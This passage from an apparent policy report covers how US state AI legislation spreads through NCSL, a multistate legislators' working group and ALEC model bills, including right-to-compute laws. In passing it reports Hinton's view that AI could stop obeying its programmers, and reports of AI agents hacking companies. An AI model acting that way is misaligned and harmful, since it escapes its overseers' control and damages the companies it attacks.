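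NCSL continued to campaign against preemption that autumn, when President Trump and House leaders were looking for another bill to attach it to. In November it brought legislators to Washington for its Capital Forum, where they met members of Congress and administration officials. It gave awards to ten senators, six Democrats and four Republicans, for championing the amendment that removed the moratorium. The next day, more than 75 legislators from both parties attended a meeting at the White House. NCSL was again one of several groups opposing preemption. MacKenzie (2025), in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, describes a separate letter from a bipartisan group of state lawmakers, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published.

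The July vote mattered a great deal for frontier rules because the moratorium would very likely have blocked the laws that California and New York enacted later that year. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) noted that the ban's defeat returned attention to the states, and named three frontier bills as the most significant state proposals. But NCSL was defending states' power to pass any AI law, including Colorado's law on discrimination and Utah's lighter rules. Legislators who thought SB 53 was a mistake could have signed the same letter as those who thought it far too weak.

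### Does NCSL lean left?

Both parties share NCSL's leadership. The presidency passed in 2025 from a Utah Republican to an Illinois Democrat, with a Montana Republican next in line and a Connecticut Democrat after him. The legislators at that year's Summit were split almost evenly between the parties. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls NCSL the "blue-leaning competitor" of ALEC, but it offers no evidence for the label, and NCSL's structure doesn't support it.

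NCSL's policy texts are better evidence for the label. Its AI policy calls for federal baseline protections, more research funding, transparency and human oversight, which sounds more like a Democratic program than a Republican one. Democrats introduced the two main AI texts of 2025. NCSL also opposed a Republican president on preemption, though nearly every Republican senator took NCSL's side. But in 2026 Cindy Ryu, a Democrat from Washington state, and Paul Cutler, a Republican from Utah, jointly introduced the revised AI policy, which keeps most of those positions and adds warnings about unnecessary regulatory burdens.

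NCSL's strongest and most consistent bias is toward state power, which doesn't lead it to favor either strict or mild rules for frontier AI. It looks well to the left of ALEC, but so would almost any organization that every legislator belongs to.

### Catastrophic risk in NCSL's work

Before 2026 the subject came up only in passing. NCSL (2024) quotes a warning about election risks such as targeted voter suppression and deepfaked public figures. In that warning, safety appears only in a list with privacy, human rights and the economy. In 2025 Rhode Island Senator Victoria Gu proposed a policy on liability insurance for AI, warning that advanced systems might cause more harm than their developers could compensate for.

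Gu's proposal became milder as it went through the committees. The first draft argued that "requiring" insurance in proportion to risk would push developers to take precautions. The version on NCSL's *Debate Calendar* (2025) argued for "supporting the development of" such insurance and asked Congress for a framework in which insurers would develop it voluntarily. It also dropped a line saying that AI's social costs should not exceed its benefits, but kept the warning about uncompensated harm. An organization that needs broad agreement between the parties tends to make changes like these, which is one reason not to expect demanding frontier rules to start at NCSL.

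NCSL's general AI policy of 2025 covered preemption, transparency, research, jobs, deepfakes and cybersecurity, but not catastrophic harm. Legislators working on frontier bills that year could not have borrowed frontier provisions from it.

By contrast, Ryu and Cutler's draft of the 2026 revision, in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026), urges the federal government to require reporting on models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety. It also calls for mandatory risk evaluations of the most advanced generative AI systems before release, including tests of whether they could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The committee kept these provisions unchanged, and the changes in NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2026) concern election deepfakes, civil rights and the government's use of AI in employment. The policy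 does not appear in the contents of NCSL's *Debate Calendar* (2026), which suggests that neither party thought these provisions were worth contesting.

If an outside body ran these evaluations, they would rank at level 5 of the strength scale, above anything states now require of frontier developers. The policy calls for "expert oversight" but doesn't specify who would do the testing. Other parts of it are weaker. Its incident database would be voluntary, whereas California already requires incident reports. It also recommends regulating AI by use, which fits hiring software better than a frontier model whose developer can't foresee every use. Most importantly, the policy is addressed to Congress, so NCSL is in effect asking for a federal rule stronger than any its own members have passed, while insisting that they remain free to pass other rules themselves.

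Before the same Summit, held in Chicago in July 2026, Pluribus News' *AI to take center stage at legislator conference* (2026) reported that AI would be a heavy focus. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, gave a talk there called "The Promise and Peril of AI." Eric Buckson, a Republican state senator from Delaware, came away alarmed. In Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026), he said he had asked whether AI could stop listening to its programmers, and that Hinton had answered, "Absolutely."

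Buckson left the session without a bill. He thought human oversight was important, but he didn't know how state lawmakers could protect people against AI's failures, and he worried that too much regulation would put the country behind its competitors. Other sessions covered more familiar topics. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states' agility in responding to AI's effects on labor market* (2026) describes one where Maroney and Utah's Doug Fiefia, a Republican, talked about retraining workers.

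By the time of the Chicago meeting, California and New York had passed their frontier laws and most states had finished their 2026 sessions. If the talk and the new policy lead to any state bills, most will appear in 2027, and their sponsors will have to get the text from someone other than NCSL.

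## Multistate working groups of AI legislators

A sponsor who needs bill text can also ask a colleague in another state. In 2023 James Maroney, the Connecticut Democrat who later moderated at NCSL's Tampa meeting, set out to make these exchanges routine. In May he described his plan for a group of legislators working on AI, and in September more than 60 of them, from over half the states, began meeting, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states. Several also belonged to NCSL's AI task force.

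The group grew out of work on data privacy. Maroney had written Connecticut's privacy act, and he said legislators had heard technology companies' objections to a patchwork of state laws "loud and clear." He wanted sponsors to settle on shared concepts and definitions early, then adapt the rest of their AI bills to their own states.

### How the group worked

Any state legislator, state official or legislative aide could join the group. An 11-member steering committee, which Maroney chaired, chose the topics. In its October 2024 launch notice, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) listed the committee's members as seven Democratic legislators, three Republican legislators and a policy director from California's privacy agency. Two of the Democrats, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, sponsored bills that closely followed Maroney's.

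The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, convened and administered the group. It also helped the committee find speakers. Experts who wanted to present could write to Tatiana Rice, the forum's deputy director for US legislation, and the forum would pass suitable material to the committee.

Meetings alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. All followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page, even the think tank's other employees could not learn the details.

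The same page advertises speakers from industry, universities, civil society and government, but few of their names are public. One known speaker is Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. In January 2025 the working group asked her to discuss the Connecticut and Texas bills then under consideration, according to EPIC (2025). She urged the legislators to prohibit algorithmic discrimination, write broad definitions without loopholes and let individuals sue.

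### One definition in three states

The drafters of every high-risk AI bill have to settle how much a system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Suppose a landlord's software scores each applicant and an employee makes the final choice. If the law covers any tool that helps with a decision, it might also cover the spreadsheet that lists the applicants. If it covers only tools that control the decision, the landlord can avoid the law by having the employee approve every score.

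Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, called this the most debated and difficult question for state lawmakers. Companies worried that laws would cover calculators and scheduling tools, while civil rights groups worried that companies could avoid the laws by having a person rubber-stamp a tool's output. The civil rights groups had some evidence from New York City, whose hiring law covers tools that "substantially assist" a decision. Researchers who checked 391 employers there found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices.

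An early 2024 draft of Maroney's SB 2, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024), covered systems built or modified to make a consequential decision or to be a "controlling factor" in one. A California bill had used that phrase the year before. The later version replaced it with the broader "substantial factor", which Rice (2024), in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*, explains as anything that helps in making such a decision and could change the result. Under that wording, a landlord using such a system would not be exempt just because an employee made the final decision.

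A committee amendment to Rodriguez's bill contains the core of that definition word for word. The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), splits that core into two numbered conditions and adds a third, that an AI system generated the factor.

In Virginia, Maldonado's HB 2094 kept Colorado's three conditions but changed the first. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), in the version before a Senate committee in February 2025, defines a substantial factor as one that "uses the principal basis" for making the decision. "Principal basis" means using the system's output without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. The landlord's software would therefore fall outside the bill as long as the employee meaningfully considered each score. The wording is odd, because a factor can be the basis for a decision but can't use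 one, and someone probably inserted the new phrase into Colorado's sentence without rereading it.

Both texts also exempt many ordinary technologies. Colorado lists 18, including calculators, spell-checkers and web hosting, and Virginia lists the same ones in the same order, with self-driving vehicles added. But Colorado's exemptions stop applying if the technology makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, and Virginia dropped that condition. A system that counted as a database would have been exempt in Virginia even if it decided who got a loan.

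The duties changed less. All three bills required developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Those businesses also had to adopt a risk management policy and carry out impact assessments. But Virginia's section on developers omitted one of Colorado's stronger requirements, to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

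Some of the shared wording is older than the working group, so it is not good evidence that a bill came from the working group. Most states take their definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The phrase "similarly significant effect" comes from the European Union's privacy regulation, and the Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia privacy acts already used similar language.

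The term "substantial factor" is better evidence. Rice and colleagues report that it first appeared in Connecticut's bill and was then carried over to Colorado's, and Pluribus News describes Maroney's bill as the model for the Colorado act. Maroney, Rodriguez and Maldonado had also appeared together at a forum for state legislators. But the group's meetings were private, so outsiders can't tell whether the text was shared in a session or in a phone call between two senators.

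### What happened to the bills

| Bill | How much the AI had to contribute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2, early draft (2024) | Control the decision | Replaced by a broader test |
| Connecticut SB 2, later version (2024) | Assist in the decision and be able to change its outcome | Passed the Senate, then failed |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | The same, through a factor that the AI generated | Signed, but never took effect |
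| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Supply an output used without meaningful human consideration | Vetoed |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | "Materially influence" the decision | Signed; due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

Although the steering committee was bipartisan, every Republican senator in Connecticut opposed SB 2 in 2024, according to CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation*, an account from the state's main business association. The bill then failed under a veto threat. Maroney tried again the next year with the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2025), which slightly narrowed the definition to cover only systems "intended" to make such decisions or be a substantial factor in them, but that bill also failed.

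Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) describes the bill as similar to Colorado's act but with more industry-friendly language. The governor nevertheless vetoed it on March 24, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy (2025).

Colorado's act lasted longest. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Polis had signed it with "reservations" and that legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. Its start date was moved from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later.

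The new act drops the category of "high-risk" systems and applies to automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the act also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That was the central duty in Maroney's approach, which Senator Rodriguez had brought to Colorado. Rodriguez also sponsored the new act, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

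Governors resisted the text in all three states. The working group could help sponsors with drafting and arguments, but its members were mostly legislators and their staff, and it gave sponsors no obvious way to win over a governor. In New York, the governor's bargaining made the state's frontier AI law resemble California's, but on high-risk AI, governors stopped the shared text from becoming working law.

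### Objections to the group

The Future of Privacy Forum's role as host raised a question about corporate influence because it takes money from companies with a stake in AI laws. It called itself a neutral facilitator and said the group dealt with the forum's corporate members only when the steering committee invited one of their experts to speak. But the forum helped find speakers, so it still had some influence over what legislators heard.

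The think tank was also friendlier to Maroney's bill than a neutral host might be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* describes SB 2 in its headline as laying the groundwork for responsible AI in the states, and Rice wrote there of policymakers building on and refining the bill's framework. None of this shows that a company got a clause into a bill. EPIC, which wanted much tougher rules than most companies would accept, also got to make its case.

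The closed sessions are harder to defend because a voter in Virginia had no way to learn which companies or advocates had spoken to the group before Maldonado filed her bill. Still, legislators need to speak frankly about problems in their own bills, and many legislative negotiations happen in private.

Others objected to coordination itself because a few sponsors could spread one regulatory plan across many states. Members of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group addressed this objection in an open letter that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published in December 2024. Sixty-two legislators from 32 states signed it. They planned to release "draft models of legislation" by early January and to gather feedback in online sessions. They added that a model from particular members did not mean anyone else in the group endorsed it. The letter was submitted as testimony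 in Maryland's Senate in 2025.

The bills partly support the members' claim of independence. Virginia rewrote the most important definition. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee, worked on his AI bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. But members can still be influenced by a text they decline to endorse. Three of the committee's ten legislators sponsored versions of one bill, and the second and third had far less drafting to do than the first.

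### The think tank's withdrawal and Princeton's forum

The Future of Privacy Forum announced on February 25, 2025, four months after the public launch, that it was leaving the working group. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, blamed "inaccurate claims" by critics of state AI legislation. He denied that the organization was importing European-style regulation, that it was partisan, that it had played any part in the Texas bill, and that government grants paid for the working group. The claim about Europe had a little truth in it, since the bills did contain language from EU privacy law, but most of that language had been in American state statutes for years.

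Polonetsky conceded none of the charges. He said the think tank was withdrawing because misperceptions about the group could affect how people saw its own wider mission. He also said that more than 90 percent of the think tank's funding came from the private sector, as evidence that it was independent of government. That may have reassured conservative critics, but it was unlikely to help with anyone worried about corporate influence.

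Seven months later, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy started a similar forum. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) announced a first meeting of legislators and staff on September 26, 2025. The forum too has a steering committee of legislators and follows the Chatham House Rule, but attendance is by invitation only. The center was also setting up an advisory council of academics and described the forum's purpose as "knowledge building rather than outcomes".

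Princeton does not appear to have formally taken over Maroney's group. Kshirsagar's announcement does not mention the group or its former host, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* calls the forum a new group offering legislators a "fresh start". The forum fills much the same role but is further removed from drafting than Maroney's group, which had allowed for members to release model bills.

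The older group continued for a while without a host. In May 2025 its members were preparing a letter against the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland Democrat on the steering committee, was trying to recruit the Republicans who had signed the December letter.

A separate letter against the ban shows how hard that may have been. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues wrote the letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, with Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor. The legislators who joined them included all seven Democrats on the steering committee but none of its three Republicans. The group seems to have done little in public under its own name since then.

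### Other groups of legislators

CSG West, the western branch of the Council of State Governments, has been more involved in drafting than Princeton has. It and a center at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, held a workshop that gave legislators tools to "draft, debate, and refine" AI legislation. According to CSG West's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), the organizers also encouraged participants to share model policies and consider introducing bills in the 2026 sessions.

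Future Caucus, a network of young legislators, set up a National Task Force on State AI Policy for its Gen Z and millennial members. *National Task Force on State AI Policy* lists briefings and shared practices as the group's main work, and the launch email adds a jointly written, bipartisan policy memo. The co-chairs are Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat who also signed the working group's open letter, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who sponsored his state's failed frontier bill. Their partnership put Fiefia in regular contact with legislators from other states, but there is no public evidence that the task force passed on the text of his bill.

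On March 3, 2026, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to President Trump, asking the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws. They objected in particular to pressure on legislators in Utah and elsewhere to drop bills "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter and, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026), organized the signers.

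The letter is weaker evidence of a lasting network than the number of signatures suggests, because 13 of them came from Ohio and no legislator signed both this letter and the working group's 2024 letter. The examples in this letter were also mostly about other subjects, such as deepfakes, young users and data centers. One Ohio signer, Thad Claggett, was still rewriting a bill that would deny AI legal personhood, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

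Like NCSL, the signers wanted states to remain free to legislate. They did not propose or endorse any bill, but they counted risks at the leading AI labs among the things a Republican legislature might reasonably regulate. That could make it easier for a Republican sponsor to introduce a bill on frontier AI.

### How much of this concerned frontier models

Catastrophic risk was a minor topic in the working group's public documents. Its list of topics includes privacy, enforcement, workforce development and intimate images shared without consent, but not catastrophic harm. In the 2024 letter, the members mentioned "loss of control" once, in a list of public concerns. The shared principles that followed were privacy, transparency and human oversight. The oversight principle covered systems that run critical infrastructure. It overlaps with concerns about frontier AI but sets no specific requirements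 for frontier developers.

SB 2 came slightly closer in 2024. It defined general-purpose AI models, required developers to make AI-generated content detectable and created a state working group to make recommendations on general-purpose models. But the definition Rice quotes is based on the range of tasks a model can perform, with no threshold for computing power, so it would have covered many models far weaker than those in frontier AI laws. Virginia's text has a similar definition, so that part of the wording spread too, without any duties concerning catastrophic harm.

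By mid-2025 some members were writing more directly about catastrophic risks. In their letter with Marcus, Gonzalez and colleagues listed these risks among voters' fears and warned that the federal ban would override laws making AI companies liable for catastrophic damage, "as the California Assembly tried to do." They defended a state's right to pass such a law but did not propose text for one.

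Alex Bores connects the group more directly to a frontier law, since he sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly and signed the working group's 2024 letter. The other lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws did not sign it. Some of them may still have attended meetings, because the group had more than 200 members and only 62 signed. But the RAISE Act's final text came largely from California at the New York governor's insistence, so Bores's membership explains little of it.

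The frontier sponsors have since acted together on their own. In September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies, they issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It called on the frontier developers to reach an agreement, verifiable by outside parties, to limit the pace of development. The sponsors said this should add to state and federal action because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

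Five legislators from three states signed that statement. The group is much smaller than Maroney's, but its members had sponsored all three full frontier AI laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes New York as building on California's law and credits Illinois with the first requirement for third-party safety auditors. Wiener sponsored the California law, and the account leaves out the governors. Still, it fits a simpler route for frontier text, in which a few sponsors work from one another's published laws without a large working group.

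Maroney himself eventually enacted a frontier provision in Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Lamont signed in 2026. The law requires frontier developers to give employees an anonymous way to report risks and to keep company leadership informed about how they are handling those reports. It covers roughly the same developers as Illinois' SB 315, according to Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*.

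Maroney had to retreat on discrimination in SB 5, which drops the broad duty of care from SB 2. Its rules for automated decisions cover employment, where companies must disclose when a system played a prominent part in a decision. It also confirms that existing discrimination laws apply. After three years of trying, Maroney called the law "a start."

Maroney had supplied the text for bills on high-risk AI in other states, but he borrowed language on frontier models. He could have taken the whistleblower provision from the California and New York statutes, which are public.

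## ALEC's model AI policies

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) publishes finished bills for any legislator to use, whereas members of Maroney's group could share drafts with one another. ALEC's library holds more than 1,000 model policies. Its members include more than 2,000 state legislators, as well as companies, trade groups and think tanks. ALEC has been adding model policies on AI since 2023. Most of them either limit what a state may do about AI or extend existing criminal law to deepfakes, and none focuses on frontier AI models.

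### How a proposal becomes an ALEC model

ALEC adopts model policies much as a legislature passes bills. According to ALEC's *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026), only an elected official can introduce a proposal. ALEC assigns the text to one or more of its eleven task forces, whose members hear from experts, debate and vote. The board of directors, all elected officials, makes the final decision. Each model policy expires after ten years unless members renew it.

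According to InfluenceWatch, a reference site on advocacy groups, a proposal must pass separate votes of a task force's legislators and its private-sector members before it reaches the board. ALEC's *Telecommunications and Information Technology Task Force Meeting Minutes* (2010) record a bill that passed both votes without opposition after representatives of Expedia and the Tax Foundation had spoken about it.

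Critics told Education Week (2012) that ALEC undermines state democracy by letting corporate lobbyists vote on bills. An ALEC task force director replied that the organization was largely a clearinghouse for ideas. A model becomes law only if a legislature passes it, but ALEC's private members vote separately on the draft, which gives them a veto they would not have in a statehouse.

A legislator has to introduce the proposal, but someone else can write it. ALEC's members adopted the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act at their July 2025 meeting in Indianapolis. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, announced in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it had drafted the act. The announcement does not name the legislator who introduced it. ALEC says that its technology and tax task forces approved the act and that its board has since finalized the text. ALEC's members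 could then introduce the act in their own states.

The act would ban taxes that single out AI, such as an extra charge on AI subscriptions, though a state could still tax AI companies the way it taxes other companies. It would also ban taxes on the computing power used to develop AI systems. That ban could affect frontier AI policy because it would stop a state from funding oversight with a tax on large training runs.

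The lettered findings in the alliance's copy skip from C to E. This small mistake could help researchers trace the text, since a state bill with the same gap would very probably come from it. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook*, a guide from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity that promotes the act, noted that no state had enacted it.

### The seven policies in ALEC's toolkit

In *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), Jake Morabito, a senior policy director at ALEC, presents seven ALEC model policies in six fact sheets, because the two on deepfakes share one.

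| Model | What it would do | Place on the strength scale |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Compute Act | Make government justify restrictions on computing | Level 0 |
| Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act | Ban taxes that single out AI | Level 0 |
| Resolution in Support of Free Market Solutions | Declare a preference for markets and existing law | Level 0 in purpose, but only a resolution |
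| Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act | Confirm that discrimination law covers AI, and limit developers' liability | Mostly off the scale, partly level 0 |
| Stop Deepfake CSAM Act | Extend the law on child sexual abuse material to AI-made images | Off the scale |
| Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act | Extend "revenge pornography" law to deepfakes | Off the scale |
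| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | Create a state AI office and a program of regulatory relief | Level 1 |

The two deepfake models show that ALEC will support new rules on AI when they target a particular crime. Morabito cites a count of at least 46 states that have passed laws on such images. That is weak evidence of ALEC's influence, because Virginia passed one in 2019, four years before ALEC adopted its models, and the cause is popular with both parties.

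Morabito describes the anti-discrimination model as a reminder that illegal discrimination stays illegal whatever tool someone uses. ALEC's summary adds that the act would not make developers liable for other people's discrimination that they neither intended nor knowingly helped. A landlord who used biased screening software could still face a claim, but the company that built it might well escape one. Maroney's bills, by contrast, required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

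At a July 2026 meeting, ALEC approved a more demanding model for one use of AI, mental health. The Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act combines a transparency requirement and a liability standard with a voluntary safe harbor for responsible developers. The technology task force approved three other new models at the meeting, on data centers, foreign censorship and crimes against children online.

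### The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act

ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would put an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under the attorney general, probably following Utah, which set up a similar office in 2024. The office would advise the legislature and run one program, but it could not regulate AI companies in general. It would recommend removing state rules that hold back AI and suggest ways to fill gaps in the law.

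The model policy defines those gaps narrowly, as failures of existing law to prevent or redress harm that is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable." Fraud and deepfakes fit this definition easily, but catastrophic risk does not, because a developer could call any disaster that has not happened yet speculative, and no court can put right a large loss of life. An office that followed the definition strictly might never recommend a frontier AI law.

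The office would also collect inventories of the AI systems that state agencies use, covering each system's vendor, purpose and cost, and whether an independent party has tested it. But under the text, agencies "may" compile these inventories, so an agency could decline.

Companies would deal with the office mainly through its Learning Laboratory. The office would choose topics to study, then accept companies whose products relate to them. A participant could apply for "regulatory mitigation", such as lower fines or time to fix a violation before any penalty. It would have to show that it had the expertise and money to test its product responsibly, that it had a plan for monitoring risks, and that the test was suitably limited. An agreement would last up to 12 months and could be extended once for the same length of time.

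Participants would also have to immediately report consumer harm, privacy breaches and unauthorized use of data. A law that requires frontier developers to report incidents is at level 3 of the strength scale, but this duty would apply only to companies that volunteered.

In a state with a frontier AI law, a mitigation agreement could in principle also reduce the fines under that law, but a widely used frontier model would probably not qualify because of the limits on scale.

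Some of the drafting looks careless. The act would expire a year after enactment and could be renewed once for another year, so an agreement signed in the sixth month could outlast the office that signed it. The definitions also place the laboratory in Section 4 and the mitigation agreements in Section 6, but they are in Sections 6 and 8. Someone probably inserted the two sections on inventories and forgot to update the numbers. As with the tax bill, a state that adopted the model without checking it would enact these errors.

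### From Montana to ALEC

The right to compute started in Montana's legislature. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced SB 212 in January 2025, and the governor signed it on April 16, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). ALEC's members approved their version three months later. Morabito writes that Montana's law "helped inspire" it, which understates the law's influence, since much of the wording is the same.

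The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) and ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* open with the same five clauses, apart from the name of the state. Their central sections match word for word and require any government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Both define computational resources broadly enough to cover data centers, software and pocket calculators.

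ALEC left out the one duty in Montana's law. Section 4 of SB 212 requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to write a reasonable risk management policy. ALEC deleted the section and the definitions that supported it, keeping only a mention of such policies in a list of interests that count as compelling. A state that passed ALEC's version could therefore still impose the duty later.

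Montana's duty was already mild, since an operator can write the policy after the system is running and only has to "consider" a recognized framework for managing AI risk. The duty covers AI that makes or substantially affects a "consequential decision". That phrase comes from the high-risk AI bills, but Montana's act never defines it, so it's unclear how it applies to a system balancing the load on a power grid. The act also exempts chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content.

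MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original bill had a stronger requirement, that operators be able to disable an AI system's control of infrastructure and return control to people within a reasonable time. Montana's legislators replaced that requirement with the risk management policy, which ALEC then dropped from its model.

Montana's Section 4 also cites an international standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently an error for 42001. ALEC removed the section, so the error could help identify whether a later bill was based on Montana's text or ALEC's.

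### New Hampshire and other states

New Hampshire considered the idea twice. In 2025 Representative Keith Ammon and two colleagues proposed a constitutional amendment, CACR 6, which the House killed. In 2026 Ammon proposed an ordinary bill, HB 1124, and played spoken testimony from an AI tool for the committee, according to Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank.

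Morabito testified for ALEC at the first hearing, telling the committee in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute* (2026) that the bill resembled Montana's law and built on many of ALEC's principles. The committee approved it 15–0, and the House passed it on a voice vote on March 11, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's advocacy affiliate, ALEC Action, then urged senators to make New Hampshire the second state with such a law. The bill went to interim study in May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law.

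Based on the older research, New Hampshire should have been one of ALEC's best chances, because its legislators have very little staff. The bill also had almost no visible opposition in the House. It still failed in the Senate, so supplying the text and the witnesses may not be enough to pass a bill.

Ohio's H.B. 392 and South Carolina's H. 4657 look closer to Montana's law than to ALEC's model. Barkley and Chinault report that both bills require risk management policies for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, a requirement ALEC had removed. Their sponsors probably worked from Montana's statute or a draft based on it. Both bills were still pending when Barkley and Chinault wrote. New Hampshire's HB 1124 seems closer to ALEC's version, since Barkley and Chinault mention no such requirement in it.

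State think tanks did much of the local work. The Frontier Institute helped with the Montana law, the Buckeye Institute testified in Ohio, and the Palmetto Promise Institute advocated for South Carolina's bill. The State Policy Network, a national network of free-market think tanks, published Barkley and Chinault's guide on its website. The guide lists the bills and sets out principles for drafting new ones, including keeping safeguards for critical infrastructure. On that point it follows Montana's law rather than ALEC's model policy.

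Americans for Prosperity promotes the same bills to legislators, with a playbook that links to both Montana's law and ALEC's model. The playbook also recommends Idaho's Senate Bill 1067, which would go further than either by preventing state and local governments from enacting or enforcing laws that disrupt the development or use of AI.

Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited time. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, the Abundance Institute and several state think tanks signed it, but ALEC did not. ALEC's members are state legislators, and it lists federalism among its principles, so it has more reason than its allies to hesitate over preemption.

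### Would a compliance audit pass the test?

Illinois' compliance audit requirement is the most demanding that any state has imposed on frontier developers. Suppose a state with a right to compute passed the same requirement, and a developer challenged it in court.

The developer would first have to show that the audit restricts its use of computational resources. Requiring a license before training a model would clearly do so, but it is less clear that an audit would, because the developer can keep training and selling its model while the auditor works. The developer could reply that the act covers any "condition" or "test" that restricts the normal use of its computers, and that it cannot operate lawfully without the audit. The state could answer that the act protects only against restrictions that infringe rights to property and free expression, and that checking a company's procedures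 infringes neither.

If the court found a restriction, the state would need to show a compelling interest, which is probably its easiest step. The act's list of compelling interests is open-ended, and preventing mass casualties is at least as serious as preventing fraud, which is on the list. The act's opening clauses also mention technology leaders' concern that powerful computing may threaten public health and safety.

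Showing that the audit is "demonstrably necessary" would be harder. Morabito told New Hampshire's legislators that the right would keep agencies focused on "tangible, proven threats." A developer would argue that catastrophic harm from its models was still hypothetical. That argument might have worked well in early 2025, but it has been less convincing since the reports in September 2026 of AI agents hacking companies.

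The court would then ask whether the law was narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive rule would achieve the state's goal. The developer could suggest published safety frameworks and incident reports as alternatives. The state's best reply is that both rely on the developer's own account of its conduct, so someone outside the company has to check. The state could add that the law covers only a few very large developers.

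A developer with an undemanding safety framework can pass a compliance audit, so the developer could argue that the audit does little to prevent a disaster. An independent risk evaluation would address the danger more directly, but it would also intrude more on the company, which makes it easier to call a restriction.

Opponents of New York's RAISE Act have already made a version of the tailoring argument. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected to the bill's annual independent audits and argued for targeting specific misuse of AI. It also warned that audits would burden small developers, an objection that is weaker against a law that applies only above a high threshold.

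NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from a trade group for online companies, calls the test strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard American courts use and one under which governments often lose. A well-drafted audit law would still have a fair chance of being upheld, especially if the court decided that an audit was not a restriction.

### Statutes and constitutions

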